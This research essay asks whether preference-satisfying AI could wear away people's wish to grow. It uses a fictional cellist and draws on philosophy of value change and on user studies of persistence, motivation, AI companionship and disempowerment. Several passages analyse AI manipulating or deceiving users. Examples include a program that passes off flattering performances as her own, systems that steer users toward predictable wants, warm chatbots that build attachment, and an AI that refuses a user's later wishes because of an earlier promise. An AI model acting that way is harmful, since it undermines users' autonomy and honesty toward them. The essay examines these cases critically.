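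All this assumes that people still wish to be different when the AI starts extrapolating. Yudkowsky insists that the process has to start "from the foothills of your current self", because starting anywhere else would mean imposing a standard of wisdom. If the cellist's AI starts after her wish has faded, it starts from someone satisfied with herself, and extrapolating her into the person she wishes she were may leave her much as she is.

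Better information might undo some losses, such as those caused by the flattering program or the discouraging forecast. But if her wish simply faded, she could know exactly how that happened and what her friends hear in Bach, and still prefer to lie down. The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007) argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that what someone would want with full information and no errors of reasoning still depends on her actual psychology. Two very different versions of a person could therefore learn all the same facts and still disagree.

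Yudkowsky sees a related problem with infants and people with brain damage, who might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued". This is one reason he proposes extrapolating humanity as a whole instead of each person separately. The cellist would then be extrapolated together with people who still want to grow, including her friends who play. That might help her if comfort had affected only a few people, but it would help much less if everyone had spent the same ten years with the same kind of AI.

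He also asks what would happen if only a minority of people wished to be better. He thinks this is unlikely, but calls his reason worthless. If it were true, he says, the programmers should not adjust a running system to get a nicer answer, since that would amount to taking over the world. They could shut it down and start again from something else, such as an idealized generic human with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them about three attempts. But an AI that started from an idealized human would no longer take its direction from what actual people want.

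It might help more if the AI extrapolated from people before it had done much for them. Yudkowsky intends his proposal as a starting point that would let humanity choose a successor, and he guesses that people would want the AI to give "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide their own future. An AI that did so little would have less opportunity to change anyone's desires. But if it looked after people for decades, any later extrapolation would begin with people it had already influenced, and relying on the first extrapolation forever would bring back some of the problems of initial reward.

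Even if designers choose well which preferences an AI should serve, the AI can still influence a person in unwanted ways. If they prioritize Derek's ambition, for example, the AI still makes him a poet, and he dislikes being a poet.

### Whether past and future desires count

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes an ideal that seems to avoid choosing between selves. A person has lived prudently if she has always acted to "best coordinate and satisfy" her past, present and future desires. Parfit doubted that anyone could take such a timeless view, since people always evaluate their lives from some point within them. An AI could do somewhat better, because it could consider the cellist at thirty and at fifty together. Its designers would still have to tell it how to coordinate desires that conflict.

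Bykvist answers that what counts is how someone feels about a life while she is leading it. He imagines a philosopher who must choose between a job at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. On Bykvist's view, how the philosopher would have felt about fiddling if he had stayed an academic doesn't matter. Bykvist's earlier article *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) reaches the same conclusion about decisions that will shape one's preferences. If he is right, ParetoUD should not let a version of the cellist who will never exist veto her lessons.

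But his principle doesn't obviously help her either. In the illustration, the person living with challenge gives challenge 2 points a step, and the content person living with comfort gives comfort 6. If these scores are comparable, comfort looks like the better life once the change is over. Bykvist could resist this conclusion, because he assumes that theorists have already filtered out preferences that aren't rational, autonomous and authentic. Contentment that an AI produced might not meet those conditions.

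He also shows that two attractive ideas can conflict. One is that a life is good for a person if she would favor it while leading it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever she led, that life is better for her. Suppose that someone living quietly scores the quiet life at 0 and a busy one at -2. If she were busy, she would be in much better spirits, and would score the quiet life at 8 and the busy one at 6. She prefers the quiet life either way, but would favor only the busy life while leading it. Bykvist concludes that preferences between two lives do not settle which is better. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case in which both versions of a person want the AI to do nothing. An AI maximizing real-time reward would influence her anyway, because the influenced version scores everything higher. They take this as a reason to distrust the objective and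 to respect what both versions want.

Bykvist also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from ideals, which are not. Someone might want to be married only if he would still want it once he was, so nothing is lost if he stops wanting it. By contrast, Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. The cellist's wish to grow may be of either kind. If she wants to be musical only for as long as it appeals to her, an AI has nothing left to honor once it stops appealing. If being musical is an ideal for her, she wants it for her later self whether or not that self agrees, and losing the wish is one of the outcomes she hoped to avoid.

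A further question is whether such a wish still counts after she has stopped having it. Bykvist holds that how well off someone is at a given time depends only on her attitudes at that time toward her life at that time. Moreno (2025) disputes this in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* Moreno thinks the view seems right because people usually don't care much about the details of their other selves' lives. For example, a young woman who loves grapes doesn't mind whether she will eat them when she is old and dislikes them. But if she does care now about what she will have later, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that.

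A desire for growth is nearly always about the future. At thirty, the cellist wants to be musical at fifty. A theory that counts only her attitudes to the present would leave out most of her desire to grow. On Moreno's view, if she is content and unmusical at fifty, she was worse off at thirty than she would have been if her wish had come true. This implies that an AI could make someone's past worse, which is strange, but perhaps no stranger than the idea that her wish for the future never mattered.

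But counting past desires doesn't by itself protect them. Moreno's approach adds up every attitude the person ever has to every period of her life. In the illustration, this gives 500 points for ten steps of comfort and 200 for ten steps of challenge. Comfort overtakes challenge at three steps, just as it does with real-time reward. The version who wants growth now scores the whole life, but she exists for only one step, so she is outweighed by the content version, who scores it at every later step.

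The designers could give more weight to the version of the cellist who wants growth. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Pettigrew's theory of decisions for changing selves takes a weighted average of what the different selves want. In the illustration, challenge scores better than doing nothing only if the version who wants growth gets more than three-quarters of the weight. The cellist might happily give her that much today, but after ten comfortable years she would probably choose other weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that reassessing the weights at each decision can lead to inconsistent plans. Fixing them at the start would avoid this, but it would give her earlier self the same authority that made initial reward so rigid.

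An AI also cannot simply honor every past desire, because people outgrow some of them, such as a six-year-old's wish to go to space. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that each of several positions a preference utilitarian might take on past preferences creates new problems. *The Desire Machine* proposes a different kind of answer, that satisfying a desire adds more to a person's well-being when its object is more worth desiring. This would explain why wanting whatever happens does not make a life good. But the AI would have to judge what is worth desiring, at least for the person concerned, so this answer lacks the neutrality of the appeal to second-order desires.

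The economist David George tried to settle such cases by using second-order preferences as the standard. Someone who takes up smoking and wishes she didn't want to smoke is worse off by her own standard, even though she now wants cigarettes and gets them. But second-order preferences can change too. According to Carroll and colleagues, George replied that most changes are in first-order preferences, and that one can still assess a person's welfare as long as the two levels do not change together. That may well be true of most smokers, but the cellist's comfortable evenings both strengthened her liking for the sofa and wore away her wish to like something else.

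## Legitimate and illegitimate ways of changing what someone values

At thirty and at forty, the cellist wants different things for her life, and neither version of her has an obvious right to overrule the other. One response is to ask how her wishes changed. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts whose argument begins in *1. Premise one* (2023). She argues from three premises: people's values can change, some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change. She concludes that designers must keep AI from causing illegitimate changes and also from preventing legitimate ones.

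### Values that could have turned out differently

Ammann's examples of value change are someone who ate meat and comes to care about animals, someone who prized courage and comes to prize compassion as well, and someone who thought honesty meant saying nothing false and later decides it also rules out other kinds of deception. To a skeptic who says these people only discovered values they had held all along, Ammann answers that a change is genuine if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to think that only a strong state can keep the peace, and nothing in the child determines which.

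Ammann's shortest argument is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never considered. They can't have started life with an opinion about everything, so they must form some of their values later.

The objection that only shallow values change makes little difference in the cellist's case. Perhaps a man who learns to love poetry wanted pleasure from the start and has just found another source of it. Even if the cellist has also wanted pleasure all her life, she could get it from playing Bach or lying on the sofa, and her AI can influence which she comes to want.

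### Who steered the change

Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure. A law passed by an elected parliament can be legitimate even if it is a bad law. Likewise, whether a value change is legitimate depends on whether it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up valuing.

In Ammann's series, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely, goes to more concerts, and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it too, but only because she joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, so that can't be what is wrong with Elsa's change. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect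 it.

Self-determination comes in degrees. Ammann discusses the case of Finley, who had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system kept showing Finley videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the system may have made it harder to stop. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

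Ammann presents the test as a starting point and accepts that it would forbid some good changes. A button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful would probably fail it.

### Causing change and blocking it

Ammann explains how AI could cause illegitimate change using the concept of performative power, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues define as a firm's ability to change the people who use its algorithmic system. A firm with little of this power can only predict its users' behavior from past data, while a firm with a lot of it can also steer them towards more profitable behavior. Ammann expects firms to push people towards simpler, more predictable wants, because predictable customers are worth more. For example, an AI assistant might improve its record by narrowing someone's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries, even if nobody intended this.

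The emphasis on predictability may be slightly too narrow, since a system could do just as well with someone whose wants change every day, as long as those wants are all easy to satisfy. But a contented cellist would be both predictable and easy to please, so the mechanism still fits her case.

AI can also block legitimate change through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, an idea that Ammann adopts. When people express a value as a number, they pay attention to what the number captures and stop noticing the rest, which makes it harder for them to see that the number was a poor measure. Students who care about their grades, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing stated criteria more thoroughly than people do. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realize that the firm should have been looking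 for something else, but an AI that sorts applications by the firm's existing criteria would pass over that candidate. An AI that suggests hobbies based on a man's present values might never suggest one that he would have to learn to like. And if the cellist's AI tracks her wish to be musical as minutes practised per week, she may start to think of the wish that way too, and find it easier to give up.

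Ammann thinks blocking such changes can harm people even if they are content with their current values. A society that arbitrarily kept its members from taking up new pursuits would restrict their freedom. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds.

A fading desire for growth seems to involve both risks. If the cellist's AI wears away her wish to grow without her having much say in it, the AI has caused a change of doubtful legitimacy. It has also made later changes less likely. Daniel, for example, went back to the concert hall only because he thought he was missing something. He could have lost his taste for jazz and still taken up gardening for the same reason, but without the wish to find out what he was missing, he would have had no reason to take up either,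 even with nobody stopping him.

People also change without wanting to. A friend may drag the cellist to a concert, or she may have a child. If she loses the wish to change, she can still come to new values in these ways, but not deliberately. An AI that keeps her life running smoothly may also make such unplanned changes less likely. But an AI that kept reviving a wish she had good reasons to give up would itself be blocking a legitimate change.

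### Four versions of the cellist

Suppose that the cellist loses her wish because of the program that turns her bowing into fine performances. She seems to direct the whole process, since she chooses to use the program every night and can stop whenever she likes. Under the test, the change is illegitimate only if directing a process requires knowing what it is. She clearly lacks that knowledge, because she thinks she is learning to play. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes the general danger that a designer can rely on people's ability to reason well and guide themselves to lead them to the designer's own ends.

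In a second version, nobody deceives the cellist. She spends her evenings pleasantly without playing, and after ten years she no longer cares about it. *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes love as changing people gradually in this way. Neither having coffee with someone nor the dinner that follows transforms a person, but decades later she may find that the relationship has changed her in ways she couldn't have imagined. The cellist likewise chose each evening on the sofa and could have chosen differently, but she never decided to spend ten years that way.

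Like Finley's case, this one falls somewhere between legitimate and illegitimate, which is a problem for the most plausible of the four tests. The test can't reject her change just because she never decided on it, since people rarely decide on their taste in food either.

In a third version, she thinks it over. She asks her AI for the best case on each side, takes lessons for a few months, talks to her friends who play, and concludes that she would rather not. Whether this change passes depends on when we say the process began. If it began when she started to think it over, she directed it, but if it began ten years earlier, the comfortable evenings may have shaped the judgment she used, and her case looks more like the one where she drifted. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

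In the last version, she promises at thirty to practise every day for the rest of her life, and tells her AI to hold her to it and ignore any later objections. At forty she wants to stop, and the AI refuses. She fully directed the start of this process but can no longer redirect it, so the two parts of Ammann's test give opposite results.

The encyclopedia entry recounts a similar case from Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Taking him at his word would justify ignoring his later wishes, but the older man will still exist and have those wishes. The same problem arises when someone with dementia no longer wants what she asked for in an advance directive.

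A shorter promise seems much less troubling. If the cellist asks the AI to hold her to her lessons for one winter, she gives up some control but gets it back in the spring. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests approaching life-changing decisions in stages that leave a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

### Changes one cannot judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a difficulty for any test that relies on people directing their own changes. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines Dracula offering to turn the reader into a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful, but that one has to be a vampire to understand why. A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches a person something she could learn only by having the experience, and changes what she cares about. Paul's main real example is becoming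 a parent. Someone facing such a choice can't decide by imagining what her new life would be like, and she doesn't know who she will be when she lives it.

The vampires' testimony is suspect because becoming vampires may have distorted what they want. Testimony about either of the cellist's possible futures has the same problem. Musicians will tell her that the years of practice were worth it, and contented people will tell her that she will be glad to stop worrying about it, but each group has values that favor its own recommendation.

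However, she already knows what an evening on the sofa is like, but not what it is like to hear in Bach what her friends hear. If she compares the two by imagining them, she can picture the comfort vividly and the music only dimly. The comfortable life would also include no longer minding that she gave up, which she can't easily picture.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Elizabeth Harman points out that people can learn a lot about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a friend become a parent. Other critics imagine a box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience that they can't describe. It would be reasonable to look without knowing what the experience is like. This argument works for a single box, but it doesn't help the cellist choose between two lives if musicians and contented people both report that their lives are good.

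Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover who they will become. That gives the cellist a reason to take lessons while she still wants to grow, but much less reason once she has lost that wish, since wanting to grow is close to wanting to discover who she might become.

Other people also have to decide when they may interfere. Akhlaghi argues in *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* that they can't base this on the person's best interests, because nobody knows in advance what her interests will be or whether her present or future interests should count. Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become. Others may interfere only when something outweighs this right, for example to stop someone who wants to find out what it is like to go on a killing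 spree. Even an honest argument can intrude on the decision, so an AI that respected this right would hesitate to talk the cellist out of her lessons, however good its reasons.

But Akhlaghi discusses only transformations that people choose. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences happen gradually over long periods. If comfort changes the cellist gradually, she may never face a decision that others could leave to her.

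### Four other tests

One could judge whether a change is legitimate by tests other than self-determination: whether the person would have endorsed the change beforehand, whether she endorses it afterwards, whether anyone deceived her, or whether she could reverse it. The table applies these tests to the four versions of the cellist, assuming that at thirty she wants never to lose her wish.

| Test | Flattered by the program | Drifted in comfort | Thought it over | Bound by her promise |
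|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement before | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Endorsement after | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No deception | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reversible | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Asking whether someone would have endorsed a change beforehand gives the wrong answer for the cellist who thought it over. Her younger self would have objected, but mainly because she had not yet learned what the older one knows. The test can also be too permissive, since people may agree to something without foreseeing its effects. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 percent of survey respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Many of them might welcome an AI that only puts on films in the evening, which advances no position.

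Economists and lawyers have studied people's later endorsement of a choice in connection with nudges, which make one choice more likely while leaving the others open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein. Mary's employer automatically enrolls her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she had started with an expensive plan, she would have liked that one just as much, so her approval can't show which plan was better for her.

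*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates such cases from those in which people already know what they want or need help with self-control. The cellist starts out needing help with self-control, but she may end up like Mary. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that when a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it only because of that change. Her approval is then an effect of the nudge, and she would approve whether or not the nudge was acceptable. In the same way, the cult made sure that Elsa would approve of her love of jazz.

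Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that Thaler and Sunstein's criterion gives no unique answer for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. They think some standard of welfare might settle such cases, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether the outcomes can be compared. Such a standard would have to include some view of what makes a life good, a question the criterion was meant to leave to the person herself.

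Like Colburn's test for covert influence, a rule against deception rules out the program but not the comfortable evenings. It may also be too strict. Suppose the cellist's teacher falsely tells her in the second winter that she is nearly past the hard part, and she keeps going and eventually loves to play. Few people would call her love of music illegitimate because of that one kind lie. The rule is more useful for recognizing harmless influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, does not treat a user's values as distorted when an AI helps her express values she already held, or when it corrects a factual mistake and her values adjust naturally.

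Reversibility is an unreliable test of whether a change is legitimate. If the cellist learns to hear what her friends hear in Bach, she probably can't unlearn it, but that is no reason to object. If she drifts into contentment, she could take up the cello again tomorrow, but she would do so only if she still wanted to. A change that removes the motive for reversing it can be permanent in practice, even if nothing else prevents its reversal.

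An obvious next step is to combine the tests. Ruan thinks that the more an AI shapes people's preferences, the greater the need for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and ways to contest what it does. Kanwal and Tran judge a course of change by the person's final preferences, but add limits on influence and factual error. *Performative Paternalism* examines four strategies for excluding illegitimate influence on values and argues that none is satisfactory alone.

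The verdict depends heavily on how the four tests in the table are combined. Requiring all four would rule out every version of the cellist, including the one who thought it over, while requiring at least one would allow every version. Dropping endorsement beforehand and requiring the other three gives results that look sensible for the program, the reflection and the promise. But it allows the cellist who drifted, whose case made comfort seem worrying.

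### In defense of contentment

Perhaps she should pass. Many religious and philosophical traditions treat wanting little as an achievement. On this view, saying that comfort "wore away" or "eroded" the cellist's wish assumes that she was better off with it. One could just as well say she used to be dissatisfied with herself and got over it. According to the encyclopedia entry, disability advocates distinguish a "mere-difference" between deaf and hearing lives from a "bad-difference". A defender of contentment could similarly hold that a life without the wish to grow is different from a life with it, but no worse.

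Suppose the cellist has a neighbor who, at thirty, is perfectly happy on his own sofa. His AI keeps finding him interesting things to watch, including one about violins. At forty he practices four hours a day and is never quite satisfied with his playing. Nobody intended this, and he didn't decide on it, just as she didn't decide to give up the cello. Most people would probably congratulate him. If they also pity her, they need a reason that doesn't depend on growth being better.

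One possible reason to regret her change but not his is that she lost something she had wanted to keep, while he had no particular wish to stay as he was. This reason doesn't depend on growth being better. But if he had valued his ease and hoped never to become ambitious, anyone who regretted her change for this reason would have to regret his too. Kanwal and Tran accept that modeling how preferences change can't settle which changes count as improvements without further normative commitments.

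The defense makes a persuasive case that losing a desire for growth isn't damage in itself. But it barely addresses the case of the cellist, who was content because she believed that the program's performances were her own. Contentment may be a good way to live, but she didn't choose it or even arrive at it knowingly.

Mill's argument might still seem to favor growth, since a person who never wonders whether she is missing something is unlikely to find out. The defender can answer that Mill's argument supports keeping the ability to change, which this person has, but doesn't support keeping the wish to change. An ambitious person who never rests is also unlikely to find out whether contentment would have suited her better.

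## Evidence on effort, attachment and value judgments

Whether an AI's help would weaken real people's wish to grow is an empirical question. Researchers who study AI users have measured several things. With the fictional cellist, they could test whether she can play a suite (ability), whether she keeps working at a hard passage (effort), whether she feels like playing (a first-order desire), or whether she wishes she felt like playing (a second-order desire). The objection to the reply depends on the second-order desire. At thirty the cellist plays badly, gives up easily and prefers the sofa, but she still wishes to be musical. Evidence that AI makes people less able or less persistent therefore doesn't show that it makes them stop wanting to be different.

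### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers and pay didn't depend on the score, so people who pressed the "skip" button were choosing not to try.

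On those last three problems, the solve rate, which measures ability, was 57 percent among people who had used the assistant and 74 percent in the group that never had it. The skip rate, which measures effort, was 20 percent among those who had used the assistant and 11 percent in the other group.

Part of this gap may come from which participants the researchers excluded. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the comparison group, which had probably lost more of its weaker members.

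The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by first giving everyone a short test without help. The comparison group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. People who had used the AI still solved fewer of the final problems, 71 percent against 77 percent. They also skipped more of them, 10 percent against 7 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

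The effect on effort seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. About 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later skipped 13 percent of the problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or explanations skipped only 5 percent and solved about as many as the comparison group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may already have been more likely to give up. All the groups had done about equally well on the opening test, which is evidence against this explanation, but only weak evidence, because three easy problems are a poor test of who will give up on hard ones.

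The third experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions. Those who had used AI later solved 76 percent of the questions and skipped 8 percent, while those who had not used it solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent. The loss of ability appeared in all three experiments. The loss of effort was clear in the third, uncertain in the second, and possibly inflated in the first.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After watching an AI finish problems in seconds, they may expect problems to take less time, so that working alone feels harder. They may also have had too little practice to learn what they can do by themselves. Another possibility is that people were simply annoyed to lose a useful helper in the middle of a task. The sidebar in the second experiment wouldn't have controlled for that, because the comparison group didn't lose anything useful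 when it was removed. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

The experiments did not reward the assistant for making people less persistent, so any such influence was a side effect. It was also an influence on behavior, which may change while higher-order desires stay the same. For example, someone who skips a fraction problem may still sincerely wish they enjoyed fractions.

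AI can also improve people's abilities. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors, role-playing exercises and coaches that asked questions. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, a sizable gain for an educational intervention.

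The team detected no change in engagement, which they measured using data such as attendance, homework completion and time spent on course websites. These are rough measures of effort, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall or a small rise.

The two sets of results are compatible. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer, and one student praised a tool for not giving homework answers right away. The assistant in the fraction experiments gave people whatever they asked for. A preference-satisfying AI could do either, depending on whether it served the student's wish to learn or the request the student had just typed.

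### Interest in the work

Intrinsic motivation is a first-order desire to do something for its own sake, because it is interesting or enjoyable. The cellist hopes to feel it about practice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did ordinary work tasks, such as writing Facebook posts, brainstorming and drafting emails, with or without AI. According to *Research*, the team's summary for employers, the researchers then measured participants' sense of control, intrinsic motivation and boredom.

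Fortune (2025) reports that using AI lowered people's intrinsic motivation to do a task without it by 11 percent and raised their boredom by 20 percent. This is closer to the cellist's problem than the skip rates are, because it concerns what people feel like doing. But most people don't hope to love writing work emails, and a dull task may seem duller just after an easy one. A change in interest over one session could also disappear by the next morning.

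Students often report the opposite effect. Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025 for *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*. About 65 percent said that AI had made them more motivated to learn, 22 percent reported almost no change, and 13 percent said they were less motivated. Opinions on independent thinking were more divided, with 56 percent reporting an improvement and 26 percent a decline.

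These students were judging changes in themselves, and the survey had no comparison group. Ninety-six percent also said that AI had made their learning more efficient, so some may have confused relief at finishing sooner with a greater desire to learn. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that access to AI makes most people lose interest.

Some trials with comparison groups have also found increases in motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes Iranian students of English who were taught with ChatGPT and ended up more motivated than a control group. It also cites increases in motivation among students who used Duolingo and related AI tools in language courses of 8 to 12 weeks. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* reports that primary school pupils gained more intrinsic motivation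 to read from science reading with AI than from traditional lessons. That study covered one grade in a single school and did not assign pupils at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Self-determination theory could plausibly explain the mixed results. According to this psychological theory, people stay motivated when they feel in control of their actions, capable, and connected to others. The reading activity gave children personal guidance, made the texts easier to understand, and included discussions with AI-generated peers. By contrast, an AI that writes someone's email may leave the person feeling that they did very little. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper on AI in education, warns that a tool can feel empowering even as it takes control from the learner.

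On this theory, help does not in itself reduce interest. This helps the reply from second-order desires, because an AI that was still trying to fulfil the cellist's wish could choose the kinds of help that make practice more appealing. But the trials measured whether students wanted to learn, not whether they cared about having that desire. In most of the trials, a teacher or researcher had decided in advance that more motivation would be good.

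### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it, both of which are first-order attitudes. The two usually go together, but a gambler can enjoy the game less each month while feeling more driven to play.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI could separate them. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

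In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. Separation distress, which the researchers measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended, rose by about 2 points a week on average. It rose faster with relationship-seeking AI, even though people felt less understood by the AI over time.

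People who had talked with relationship-seeking AI for a month also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by about 6 points. The researchers found no such difference a month after a single conversation. They classified 23 percent of the month-long participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would add one person to this group.

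Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. That makes the rise less alarming, because people are often sad when something ends. At the end of the study, 44 percent chose to say goodbye to their AI. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the shorter or longer study, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

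The randomized comparison between warm and cold versions is firmer evidence. It shows that a designer's choice about an AI's personality can change what people want a few weeks later. The simulations of recommender systems could not show this, because their users were not real. The experiment also shows that early ratings can mislead developers, who often train models on people's reactions to short conversations. The early ratings would have overstated how much people continued to like the warmer versions.

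As far as anyone knows, though, nobody in this experiment lost a desire to grow. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in emotional or social health between users of the warm and cold versions, and they did not ask whether people were glad to want the AI's company. Someone can become attached to a chatbot and wish they weren't. The paper mentions that half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones. People often use the word lightly, but those who say it with regret resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because years of smartphone use have changed their behavior without removing their wish to behave differently.

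Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed AI users for longer by recontacting people from a 2024 experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. In that experiment, 89 American adults used an AI for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as managing stress or talking through personal struggles. Another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered a survey on problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

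Problematic use was uncommon. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The five weeks of assigned use had left no detectable difference. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier reported more problematic use, especially if they now used it to manage their feelings. The motives included company, escape, entertainment and getting things done, so we can infer little from them about whether people wanted to improve themselves.

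The result is mildly reassuring, but with groups this small, only fairly large effects would show up. The 35 people who didn't answer were younger and more impulsive on average, and more of them had reported a mental health condition. The original questionnaire on problematic use had an item about trying to cut down and failing, which would have come close to identifying unwilling users. Suh and colleagues left it out because it overlapped with a question about dependence elsewhere in their survey.

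### Changes that nobody regrets

Experiments can miss what happens when people bring real problems to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* analyzes 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used language models to look for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgments that are not the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values.

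They mainly measured the potential for harm. For example, a conversation has potential for distorted value judgment if a user keeps asking whether a partner is behaving wrongly, the AI gives confident verdicts, and the user accepts them without further thought. Severe potential was rare. It was most common for false beliefs, at about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). For value judgments and actions, the rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

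The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018 percent, but no case of a distorted value judgment.

Their method could easily have missed one, as they acknowledge, because it could detect such a case only if the user recognized the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who came to regret an AI's moral verdict a week later would probably not go back and say so. People may also never notice the change, or notice it only years later, as happens to some people who lose themselves in a relationship. If an AI had changed what someone valued and the person was now content, they would have no regret to report.

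The same problem affects users' ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This sample did include some apparent cases of distorted value judgment, and users rated them well below average. But the method often identified these cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings show that people dislike having their judgment distorted once they notice it has happened.

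This matters because developers use such ratings in training. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, on conversations designed to prompt an AI to take over someone's judgment. Using the model to select answers had little effect on how often the AI did so.

The method is even less likely to detect how the cellist changed during her comfortable evenings. She may ask only for films, dinner and music, never for a moral verdict. The first step of the analysis removes conversations that seem to have little to do with disempowerment, so it might remove hers. Any that remained would be judged one at a time, but it took ten years of them to change her. The study provides useful evidence that dramatic and recognized cases are rare among Claude's users, but little evidence about a slow loss of ambition.

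### Valuing effort and taking the shortcut

The closest evidence about second-order desires comes from *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (Tran, Harper and Price, 2026), an interview study of 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course that allowed some use of AI. Twelve of them said they valued learning through effort but felt drawn to AI as a way to avoid it.

Seven students limited their use of AI to protect their learning. One used it only to check work after making a serious attempt, and another used it only for syntax questions. Five used it in ways they thought conflicted with their own values. One of them said that working alone made her feel she had "actually got it", but she routinely pasted her errors into ChatGPT and used the new code it produced.

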